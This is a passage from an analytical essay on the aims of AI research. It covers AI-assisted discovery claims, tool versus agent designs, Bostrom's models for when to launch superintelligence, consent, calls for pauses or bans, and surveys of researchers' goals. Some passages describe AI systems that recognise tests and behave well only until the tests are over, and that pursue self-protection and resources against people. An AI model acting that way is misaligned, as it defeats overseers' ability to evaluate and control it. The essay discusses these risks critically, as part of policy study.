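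Like Good, Amodei expects AI systems to help build better ones, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because the better systems will face the same limits. An associate editor of the book in which Good's 1962 essay appeared similarly thought some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. His example was psychical research, in which good scientists had worked for decades without a decisive result. A sceptic would say that psychic phenomena do not exist, so no amount of intelligence could have found them.

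### What AI systems have discovered so far

AlphaFold is the clearest success. Since 1994, researchers in a regular contest called CASP have predicted protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so entrants can't simply look up the answers. AlphaFold did far better than the other entrants in 2020. Amodei points out that it succeeded where decades of carefully designed physical models had failed. He also calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain", so its success doesn't show that scientific work requires general intelligence.

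Mathematics is a good field for testing machines because people can check a finished proof. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on a set of very hard problems called FrontierMath. When it introduced the hardest group of problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of this group, and that Epoch now considered it too easy to distinguish between the best models. This is remarkable progress, but the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

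A machine makes a discovery only if nobody has answered the question before, which can be hard to establish. In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that had listed them as open, replied that the model had found published solutions he didn't know about. GPT-5 hadn't solved the problems itself, but finding the solutions was still useful, since a mathematician could otherwise waste months on a problem that someone else has solved.

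On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it has not released, according to The Next Web. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

A Lean proof is much better evidence than a company's word, but Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in. A mathematician still has to check that this statement means what the manuscript claims, that nobody has proved it before, and that it is worth knowing. By 7 October, outside mathematicians had had only a day to look at the manuscripts, so the number 722 is a better measure of how much the model can write than of how much it has discovered.

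In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things, and tools such as CRISPR depend on them. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

The two accounts may both be true, because "helped to discover" could mean anything from suggesting the main idea to tidying up an analysis. To find out what Claude added, someone would have to compare what the Copenhagen researchers knew before they shared their findings with what they or Anthropic knew afterwards. A better test would be to give the same information to other scientists and see how soon they reached the same conclusion. The enzyme is the closest of these cases to the discoveries in Amodei's forecast,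 but it is also the one in which Claude's contribution is hardest to measure.

### Services, scientists and teams

The benefits Amodei describes might not need an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions over time. They might come from tool AI, which answers or computes on request and pursues no goals of its own. Amodei, however, wants an agent. His "virtual biologist" would invent methods, design experiments and run them, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that he means a tool for analysing data. His reason for wanting more than that is that biology often lacks good data, and a program that only analyses data can't produce any.

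In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that people could instead get superhuman results from many separate AI services, each of which does a limited task and then stops. To develop a drug, for example, researchers could use one service to suggest molecules, another to predict which are poisonous and a third to plan the tests. Drexler counts developing new services as a service too, so AI could speed up AI research, as Good expected, without any one machine redesigning itself or having plans of its own.

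In *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, Erler and Müller (2025) also consider a future in which people consult several superhuman advisers, each for a different purpose. They point out that narrow superhuman systems already exist, such as AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But they wonder whether a world with only narrow systems could last, since people who could build many of them might soon be able to build an AGI.

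With Drexler's services, someone would also still have to decide what the problem is. Roitblat uses climate change as an example. People can treat it as a problem of removing carbon from the air, putting less into it, or living with the effects, as Venice does with its flood barrier. Separate services could work on any of these once somebody had chosen. A service could also list the options and estimate what each would cost. But choosing one partly means choosing between different people's interests, and many people would want to make that choice themselves even if a machine could make it.

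In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would try to understand the world without acting on it. One part would come up with theories that explain the available data and estimate how likely each of them is. Another would use these theories to answer questions. To find the probability that an answer is right, it would add up the following product for every theory:

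P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

Suppose the data makes one theory of a disease 70% likely and a rival theory 30% likely. A new drug has a 90% chance of working if the first theory is right, and a 20% chance if the rival is. The system would calculate that the drug has a 69% chance of working (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). It could also identify the experiment that would best distinguish between the theories, and researchers could decide whether to run it. This partly answers Amodei's objection to tools, because a system that only answers questions can help produce better data if people run the experiments it suggests.

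However, anyone could turn such a system into part of an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. The combined system would have goals even though Scientist AI itself would not. Keeping Scientist AI a tool therefore depends on the people who have access to it as well as on its design.

Dietrich and colleagues prefer teams in which people and machines work together throughout a project. They contrast this with AlphaFold, where a person sets the goal, leaves, and comes back for the answer. The AlphaFold approach works only if people can specify the goal completely in advance, as they can when they want the structure of a particular protein. On a problem such as finding the cause of Alzheimer's disease, the team may have to change its intermediate goals as it learns more, and Dietrich and colleagues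 expect people and machines to do better if they discuss these changes.

They hope machines could offset human weaknesses such as a reluctance to give up a belief when the evidence is against it. A machine that argued well against a scientist's favourite theory might save her years of work. But they think a good team member also needs to care about its own goals and those of its colleagues, so they propose an agent that works with people, rather than a tool or an agent that works alone.

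### Whether people will choose agents anyway

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outperform tools, and that competition will therefore favour them. One reason is that people are slow. Suppose a programming tool suggests a change in one minute, a computer tests it in another, and a person takes 30 minutes to review it before the tool can continue, so each round takes 32 minutes. An agent that didn't wait for the review would take two minutes, so it could try 16 times as many changes in a day. A company that insisted on the review might lose customers to a competitor that skipped it.

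Branwen's other reason is that choosing actions can make a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its own data, calculations and experiments will often learn more than one that has to accept whatever people give it. For example, a student who can ask questions usually learns faster than one who can only listen, because she knows best what she doesn't understand.

Chalmers reached a similar conclusion about AI without goals of its own. He thought it might be a useful first step, and less risky in responsible hands. But he thought relying on it would probably be "unstable in the long run", because somebody would eventually build machines with abilities like ours, including the ability to act on their own.

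Competition doesn't always favour the fastest product. Airlines don't let pilots skip safety checks to save time, because crashes are expensive and regulators would ground the planes. Customers who have to pay for an agent's mistakes may also prefer a slower system. Branwen's argument is therefore stronger where mistakes are cheap, or where someone else pays for them.

His argument about speed also depends on how much of the work is waiting. If an experiment on mice takes 90 days, having a person spend a day reviewing the plan adds only about 1%. Reviewing many experiments at once would cost more money but take hardly any more time. A company that ran 10,000 such experiments in parallel would need about 110 full-time reviewers, which is few compared with the staff those experiments would need today. People could therefore stay in charge of decisions in much of medical research with little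 loss of the speed that Amodei hopes for.

The pressure to take people out of the process is much greater in software, where a test may take a minute. Much of AI research is software work of this kind, and an intelligence explosion depends on AI research.

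## Weighing superintelligence against its risks

Someone can share all of Good's and Amodei's hopes and still think nobody should build a superintelligence, because it might cause human extinction. Whether the gains justify the danger depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how long people could wait, whose lives count, and who is entitled to decide.

### A bet on a longer life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and doing without superintelligence won't save them. He considers only the interests of people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view.

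Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, new medicine will give her another 1,000 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability p of disaster, launching it now gives her an average of 1,000 × (1 − p) years, so she gains if

1,000 × (1 − p) > 40, or p < 96%

At a risk of 90%, for example, she can expect 100 years on average, although nine times out of ten she dies immediately. Bostrom uses 1,400 years instead of 1,000, because that is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The limit depends on both numbers:

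| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it goes well | Highest risk at which she gains |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 96% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |

The third row applies if ordinary research, perhaps with narrow AI tools, would let her live 200 years anyway. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that Bostrom had treated this possibility as a side issue. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far.

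The calculation also gives a year of life nine centuries from now the same value as next year. Bostrom tries discounting future years by 3% a year. If her chance of dying is the same every year, as he assumes, 1,000 years are then worth about 32 undiscounted years and 40 years are worth about 18, so the limit falls from 96% to 44%.

Most people are also cautious with their lives. Few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying now. Bostrom allows for this caution with a figure from health economics, under which twice as many remaining years are worth only about 1.67 times as much. The coin toss is then a bad bet, but the 96% limit falls only to about 91%.

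Another reader objected that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines. Suppose the woman has a 10% chance of living 1,000 years that are as bad as the promised years are good. She then gains only if the risk of death is below 76%. Bostrom leaves such outcomes out of his models, and nobody knows how likely they are.

### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, rather than today or never. If researchers are making it safer, the woman may do better to wait, though she might die before the launch.

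Suppose the risk is 50% now and falls by a tenth each year, and she has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so she would live another 40 years on average.

| Wait | Chance that she lives to see the launch | Risk at launch | Years she can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 500 |
| 5 years | 88% | 30% | 627 |
| 10 years | 78% | 17% | 652 |
| 20 years | 61% | 6% | 585 |
| 40 years | 37% | 0.7% | 390 |

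The first year of waiting cuts the risk by five percentage points, which is well worth a 2.5% chance of dying. By the tenth year, another year cuts it by less than two points. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk now, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. In this example, it gives about nine and a half years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes results for many other cases, using 1,400 years:

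| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when safety research makes moderate progress, because very fast research is soon finished and research that achieves nothing is not worth waiting for. The top row also shows how much the answer depends on valuing distant years fully. With no progress and a 50% risk, a 3% discount changes Bostrom's answer from launching at once to never launching.

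Assuming a constant death rate overstates the harm of waiting. At 170,000 deaths a day, less than 1% of the world's population dies each year, not the assumed 2.5%, because most deaths are among the old and most people are not old. With a death rate of 1% in the formula, the best wait in the example rises from nine and a half years to nearly 18.

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Safety researchers can only study weaker systems until AGI exists, when they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He therefore expects safety research to progress very rapidly for some weeks or months after AGI arrives and fairly fast for about another year, before slowing down again. He recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth": moving quickly to AGI, then pausing briefly before using it widely.

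This works only if people can build the system without letting it do harm, and if they act on what the tests show. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. A system with an 80% risk would soon fail, but one with a 20% risk would pass four times out of five, and a few tests could hardly distinguish it from one with a 10% risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) raises the worse problem that a capable system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, so the results are useful only if the system is already honest.

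### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's best-known work on this subject, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), also counts future people. It estimates how many people could live among the stars of our supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. If ten billion people could live around each of ten trillion stars, every second of delay in settling those stars loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

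Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though the argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that future, to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

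In the earlier example, where the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, such a person would wait about 170 years rather than nine and a half. By then, another year would reduce the risk by only about one part in a billion. But this assumes that nothing else could destroy humanity first. If other dangers, such as engineered diseases, had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year and superintelligence would end them, the best wait would be about 38 years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk from superintelligence against such other dangers and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more risk than that.

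The 2003 paper already noted that people who care only about those now alive should give more weight to speed, so Bostrom has not simply changed his mind. In the online discussion, he says he doesn't endorse this person-affecting view as the whole truth but thinks it may be part of a more complicated view.

Bostrom's critics reply that living people care about the future too. Many want their grandchildren to have children, and would be horrified by a plan that gave everyone now alive a long and happy life and then ended humanity. Bostrom answers that governments spend far more on current citizens than on, say, storing nuclear waste safely for later generations. That shows that people care less about the distant future than about the present, but not that they are indifferent to whether humanity has a future. Bostrom's 2026 figures leave out any such concern.

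### Consent

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether they want him to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, he says, AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

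In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström calls for democratic consent from voters who understand the risks. He suggests a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable minimum, and complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He doesn't think every person should have a veto, because that would rule out almost any large project. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in return for living to 1,000.

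A majority vote would still expose some people to a risk they had rejected, and people differ in how long it is in their interest to wait. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, someone in her late eighties with a 10% chance of dying each year does best if the launch is about four months away, while someone with a 1% chance does best to wait nearly 18 years. Bostrom thinks that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. But policymakers who claim to favour these people should ask them whether they want to take the risk.

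Accepting a risk once also doesn't mean accepting it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction, in the hope that it would save us from other dangers. Häggström points out that if each new model carried that risk, the risks would add up. After 35 models, humanity's chance of having survived would be slightly less than half.

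### The case for stopping

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing centres it needs, and on research into better algorithms. They think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. According to Bostrom, they do seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest first using genetic engineering to produce people clever enough to build it safely.

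Häggström explains the reasoning behind such fears. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and nobody yet knows how to make sure an AI system has the goals its builders intended. A system with almost any goal has reasons to protect itself and gather resources, since both would help it achieve that goal. If it were much more capable than people, it could take what it needed from them.

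This makes a catastrophe possible, but "almost certainly" is a much stronger claim. Häggström quotes Amodei's reply that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. Häggström thinks Amodei should explain what he has seen that makes this story wrong. That is fair, but both sides owe evidence, because we can't predict how a system with a particular training will behave from general reasons for AI systems to gather resources.

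Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and supporters of a ban is therefore about probabilities. Under Bostrom's own basic model, it would also be best never to launch if the risk were 99% and never fell. If the risk fell by 1% a year, it would be best to wait 35.5 years.

People can support a ban on superintelligence without thinking doom is almost certain. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute's reasons include unemployment, loss of freedom and threats to national security as well as extinction. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence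 Ban* (2025), the first supporters ranged from Prince Harry to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported more than 50,000 supporters.

The second condition answers Häggström's complaint about consent, and a poll suggests that the public has not consented. A commenter on plex's link to the text (*Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025) reports that 64% of people thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, while 5% supported the current fast and unregulated development. The first condition is harder to apply because scientists would have to agree about the safety of a system that nobody had built, and Bostrom expects the most useful safety research to be possible only once the system exists.

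Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt their armed forces, which would move work on AI from public companies to secret military projects. Computers might keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards sudden and harder to control. Or a short pause might become permanent because there would always be a reason to wait a little longer. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they count less against a ban for someone who thinks the risk is 90% than for someone who thinks it is 5%.

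### If rivals would build it anyway

People who accept that superintelligence is dangerous often work towards it anyway because they expect someone less careful to build it if they stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has tried to find a middle way by showing that a careful company can succeed, so that others will compete to be safe.

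Suppose a careful company's system would have a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 20% risk. If the careful company drops out of the race, the risk is 20%. If it stays in and each company is equally likely to finish first, the average risk is 15%, so staying seems right.

But competition may make both companies hurry. If hurrying adds five percentage points to each company's risk, the average returns to 20%. The careful company has then gained nothing, and everyone has had less time to prepare. The argument from rivalry works only if the company is safer than its rivals, has a good chance of winning, and doesn't speed the others up much. A company is badly placed to judge whether it meets these conditions, because it makes money by deciding that it does.

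Still, a company that pauses can't make its competitors pause too. Bostrom thinks the least harmful kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new laws and ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause has to be short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. When the risk is 50% or more, most of the waits in Bostrom's table are longer than that, so they would require agreement between companies and between countries.

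Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest computing centres were idle. Each would be tempted to cheat if it thought the other would. This is a reason to improve inspection, but also to expect an agreement to take time.

The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites China in opposing a complete halt, but argues that companies should devote at least 75% of their computing power to serving users and researchers instead of to AI systems that improve themselves. It also calls for a government effort to cure cancer before the end of Trump's term, which is sooner than even Amodei expects a cure. If existing models can deliver much of the promised medicine, people lose less by delaying superintelligence, but the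 column offers little evidence that they can.

### Calls to slow down from inside the laboratories

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI which automates AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for companies and countries to slow down together. They didn't ask their own companies to slow down alone, because every company and country is under pressure not to.

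Amodei then wrote in a September essay that AI companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday.

The promises became more specific on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what builders and governments do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also try waiting 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

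Amodei wants the law to go further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles he proposes for legislation, including independent evaluators inside companies and powers for officials to block a dangerous model. Another would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. He thinks a complete halt would be hard to achieve and undesirable.

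A fixed wait after each generation would greatly slow an intelligence explosion. In the 1996 argument that Chalmers quotes, infinitely many doublings of speed fit into four years. With a wait of 60 to 90 days after each generation, ten generations would take at least 600 to 900 days, however fast the machines worked.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. They want society to limit how far superintelligent systems can exceed human intelligence, and to require new safeguards before systems pass each threshold. They argue that people might lose control even of a system that follows instructions if nobody can understand its decisions. Their proposal partly gives up the goal of exceeding humans, since some of the problems people most want solved may require a machine whose reasoning they can't follow.

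Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic has slowed down. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original pretraining date or will see the new one. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for some of the delay. But Anthropic had already told investors in an October document that it was delaying a new model for more than a month, and false statements in such a document carry legal penalties. It has also moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, which is expensive if the slowdown is only for show.

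A six-week delay is short, but we can estimate whether it would be worthwhile across the whole field. About seven million people die worldwide in six weeks. If the risk of extinction is 50% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, six weeks of research lowers it by 0.6 percentage points. In a population of eight billion, that prevents about 48 million deaths on average. The delay is then clearly worthwhile, even if superintelligence would have saved all seven million. At the same rate of progress, the delay saves as many lives as it loses when the risk is about 7%. Below that, only people who also count future generations or object to the lack of consent have a good reason to delay.

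### Machines as humanity's successors

A few writers think the end of humanity might not be a loss if machines that were better than us took our place. They value superintelligent machines for their own sake, not for curing diseases or doing any other work for people.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described future machines as our descendants, which would inherit our culture rather than our genes and eventually outgrow us as children outgrow their parents. In *After the Humans Are Gone* (2007), the philosopher Eric Dietrich argued on moral grounds that the best thing we could do would be to build machines with our better qualities and then let our species die out. He argued that evolution left people with tendencies to cruelty and prejudice that they can't fully overcome, and that we could build machines without these tendencies. Long afterward, he and his colleagues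 argued against building human-level AI.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines through reward, argues that succession from humans to AI is inevitable. He reasons that nobody can decide for the whole world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. He thinks people should prepare for succession and could be proud of it. His first premise, that nobody can decide for the whole world, is a version of the argument from rivalry. If countries can agree to limit AI, succession is not inevitable. Even if it were, that would not show that it is good.

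*Astronomical Waste* makes it harder to dismiss successors just because they are machines. Bostrom's larger estimate of the lives at stake, about 10²⁹ for each second of delay, assumes that most of those minds would run on computers. Anyone who counts such lives as a reason to avoid extinction has to consider whether machines that replaced us might also have good lives.

Superintelligent machines might also have no experiences at all. In his 2014 book, Bostrom warned of a society full of technological marvels with nobody in it to enjoy them, which is what would remain if such machines replaced humanity. A machine's intelligence wouldn't show that it has experiences, since it might design better machines without feeling anything, and there is no accepted test for whether it does. Testing the machines' morality would also be difficult, because a machine could learn to say kind things without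 being kind.

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to judging humanity from outside in this way. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought we would be entitled to take our own side, and that this loyalty is not a prejudice like racism. Dietrich could reply that people have used loyalty to their own group to excuse much of the cruelty he wants to end. But machines as good as the ones he describes would be unlikely to remove people who wanted to live, and they could have good lives without humanity dying out to make room for them.

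## Who sets the purpose of AI research

Few researchers choose a purpose by weighing arguments like Newell's or Good's. Most learn the field from textbooks, apply for available funding and work on what their employers want. Surveys, company statements and contracts can show which purposes people adopt this way, but not whether those purposes are good.

### What a leading textbook cited

*That's AI?* (Sweeney, 2003) compared what AI researchers said they were doing with what they built. Sweeney began with eight textbook definitions of AI that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had sorted into four groups in their own 1995 textbook. The field seemed evenly divided, with two books defining AI as machines that think like humans, two as machines that act like humans, two as machines that think rationally and two as machines that act rationally.

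She then classified the research that Russell and Norvig cited by the kind of machine it was about. Of the 1,374 items in their bibliography, she set aside 378 that she couldn't find or that belonged to other fields, such as psychology, which left 996. A work counted as human thinking if its machine modelled how people reason, as the General Problem Solver did, and as human behaviour if the machine only reproduced patterns in what people do, like the chatbot Eliza. It counted as ideal if the machine was meant to find the right answer, whatever a person would have said.

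| What the machine does | References |
|---|---|
| Models human thinking | 22 |
| Imitates human behaviour without modelling the thinking | 5 |
| Aims at ideal thinking or behaviour | 987 |
| Imitates animal behaviour | 9 |

Only 27 of the 996 works fitted the aim of building machines that behave like humans. The rows add up to more than 996 because some works belong to two classes. All of the 27 except Eliza are also among the 987, since a program can reason as people do and still be designed to find the right answer. The two aims therefore conflict less than the totals suggest. Even so, 961 works, or 96%, aimed at an ideal without trying to resemble people or animals.

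People outside AI research expected AI to resemble humans. Sweeney looked up the term in ten computer science and general reference works, and nine defined it that way. One reason she gave for preferring ideal machines is that a seriously ill patient may not survive human error, so a hospital wants a machine that avoids it.

Her categories describe machines rather than the reasons for building them. A program that plans the best delivery routes counts as ideal whether its builders want to replace a clerk or to find routes that no clerk could. Her results suggest that explaining or copying people was a minority interest, but they can't distinguish the aim of doing human work from the aim of exceeding human abilities.

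The survey also records what one textbook treated as important by 1995. Sweeney repeated it with the references in a 1992 textbook and got a similar result, although some classes changed by 10–20%. Today's language models would be hard to classify, because companies train them first to imitate human writing and then to give good answers.

### What researchers say they want

Asking researchers about their aims is more direct. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

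O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, quote a survey result in which, given two options, 77% of respondents prioritised "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% chose "the direct pursuit of AGI".

These options overlap. Someone who never wants AGI would choose the first option, and someone who wants AGI as soon as it is safe might choose that option too. When AAAI asked about each goal separately, respondents supported several at once. For example, 89% said it was valuable or essential for research to focus on human-level reasoning, and 92% said the same about reasoning in particular domains.

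The 77% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If only 31% answered the AGI questions, the 77% would be about 113 of 147 people.

In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) suggests that most of these experts would agree that AGI distracts from better-defined goals. Their answers don't show this, since a person can put safety first without thinking AGI is a distraction. A safer conclusion is that AGI is not the field's agreed main goal. Salvaggio also cites the finding that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but someone who doubts those methods might still want AGI more than anything else.

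O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They emailed nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people in universities or research organisations. They asked whether AGI was inevitable but did not define the term. About half the respondents agreed, a quarter disagreed and a quarter did neither.

Surveyed researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Perhaps people see less point in holding back something they expect to happen anyway, or enthusiasts find it easier to believe that AGI is coming. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* warns that this sense of inevitability gives governments an excuse not to act. The survey can't show whether it has that effect, but a quarter of the researchers rejected the idea that AGI is inevitable.

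Most respondents also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. One plausible reason, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, is that even top universities have a fraction of the computing power of large companies. A professor who wants to study the most capable models therefore usually has to study whatever a company has decided to build. University researchers may also resent having lost influence. One respondent wanted AI to do the laundry and cleaning, and complained that it helps with intellectual tasks instead.

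### Six traps in choosing a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as a "north-star goal", a single aim that guides the whole field. They describe six traps that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. The examples below about Nobel Prize winners, energy and trade unions come from Salvaggio, who helped write the paper and later explained it to policymakers.

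| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals and think they agree. | For Amodei, AGI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. For Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, it is a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. |
| Supercharging bad science | Researchers with a vague goal can count almost any result as progress. | Researchers claimed that a model had "imagination" because it could link objects to a wider visual context. |
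| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat a choice between values as a technical matter. | Researchers propose measures of "universal intelligence" without discussing which abilities a society should want. |
| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck lead people to adopt a goal with too little merit. | Researchers compete for top benchmark scores, which bring prestige but are a poor guide to performance in real use. |
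| Generality debt | People put off hard decisions because they expect a general system to deal with them. | Some experts favour using more energy now in the hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis. |
| Normalized exclusion | People with relevant knowledge, or a stake in the outcome, have no say. | Trade unions have had little input into AGI, although its builders expect it to transform work. |

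The claim that consensus on AGI is an illusion has the most support. Salvaggio describes a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. During it, the description of AGI changed from something that does "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" to systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio notes that calculators might meet the second description.

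It is less clear that AGI makes the other problems worse. For *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Blili-Hamelin and two of his colleagues on the paper, and Blili-Hamelin said that every problem they describe under bad science also exists without AGI. One way to find out whether AGI aggravates these problems would be to check whether papers that aim at AGI test a clear hypothesis less often than similar papers with other aims. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer examples and arguments but no such comparison.

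### Many goals or one

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. For example, "halve the number of tumours missed in hospitals that have no radiologist" is more specific than "use AGI to improve medicine", because a hospital could find out whether anyone had achieved it, and patients could say whether they cared more about something else.

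Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue for having many goals partly on historical grounds. For decades, researchers neglected the neural networks behind today's AI, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. If everybody had worked on expert systems, nobody would have been ready when they disappointed. The group would therefore spread computing power more evenly among different goals and methods.

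Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also respond to the view that AGI should remain the shared goal but needs a better definition. Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example, proposed levels of AGI modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work may avoid some of the traps. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that he had been surprised by how many accounts of AGI were thoughtful.

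They still reject AGI as the shared goal, for three reasons. People often choose it because they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. The term also carries so much hype that a careful definition won't stop people from reading their hopes and fears into it. And researchers who pursue AGI often overlook what people need. If the field wants one overall goal, they suggest that it be to support and benefit human beings.

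The objection to a single vision applies to the field as a whole, not to individual laboratories. If researchers should pursue many goals, some may reasonably pursue AGI, and they can set specific targets for it. For example, anyone could tell whether a robot had met Nilsson's challenge of running office errands for a year.

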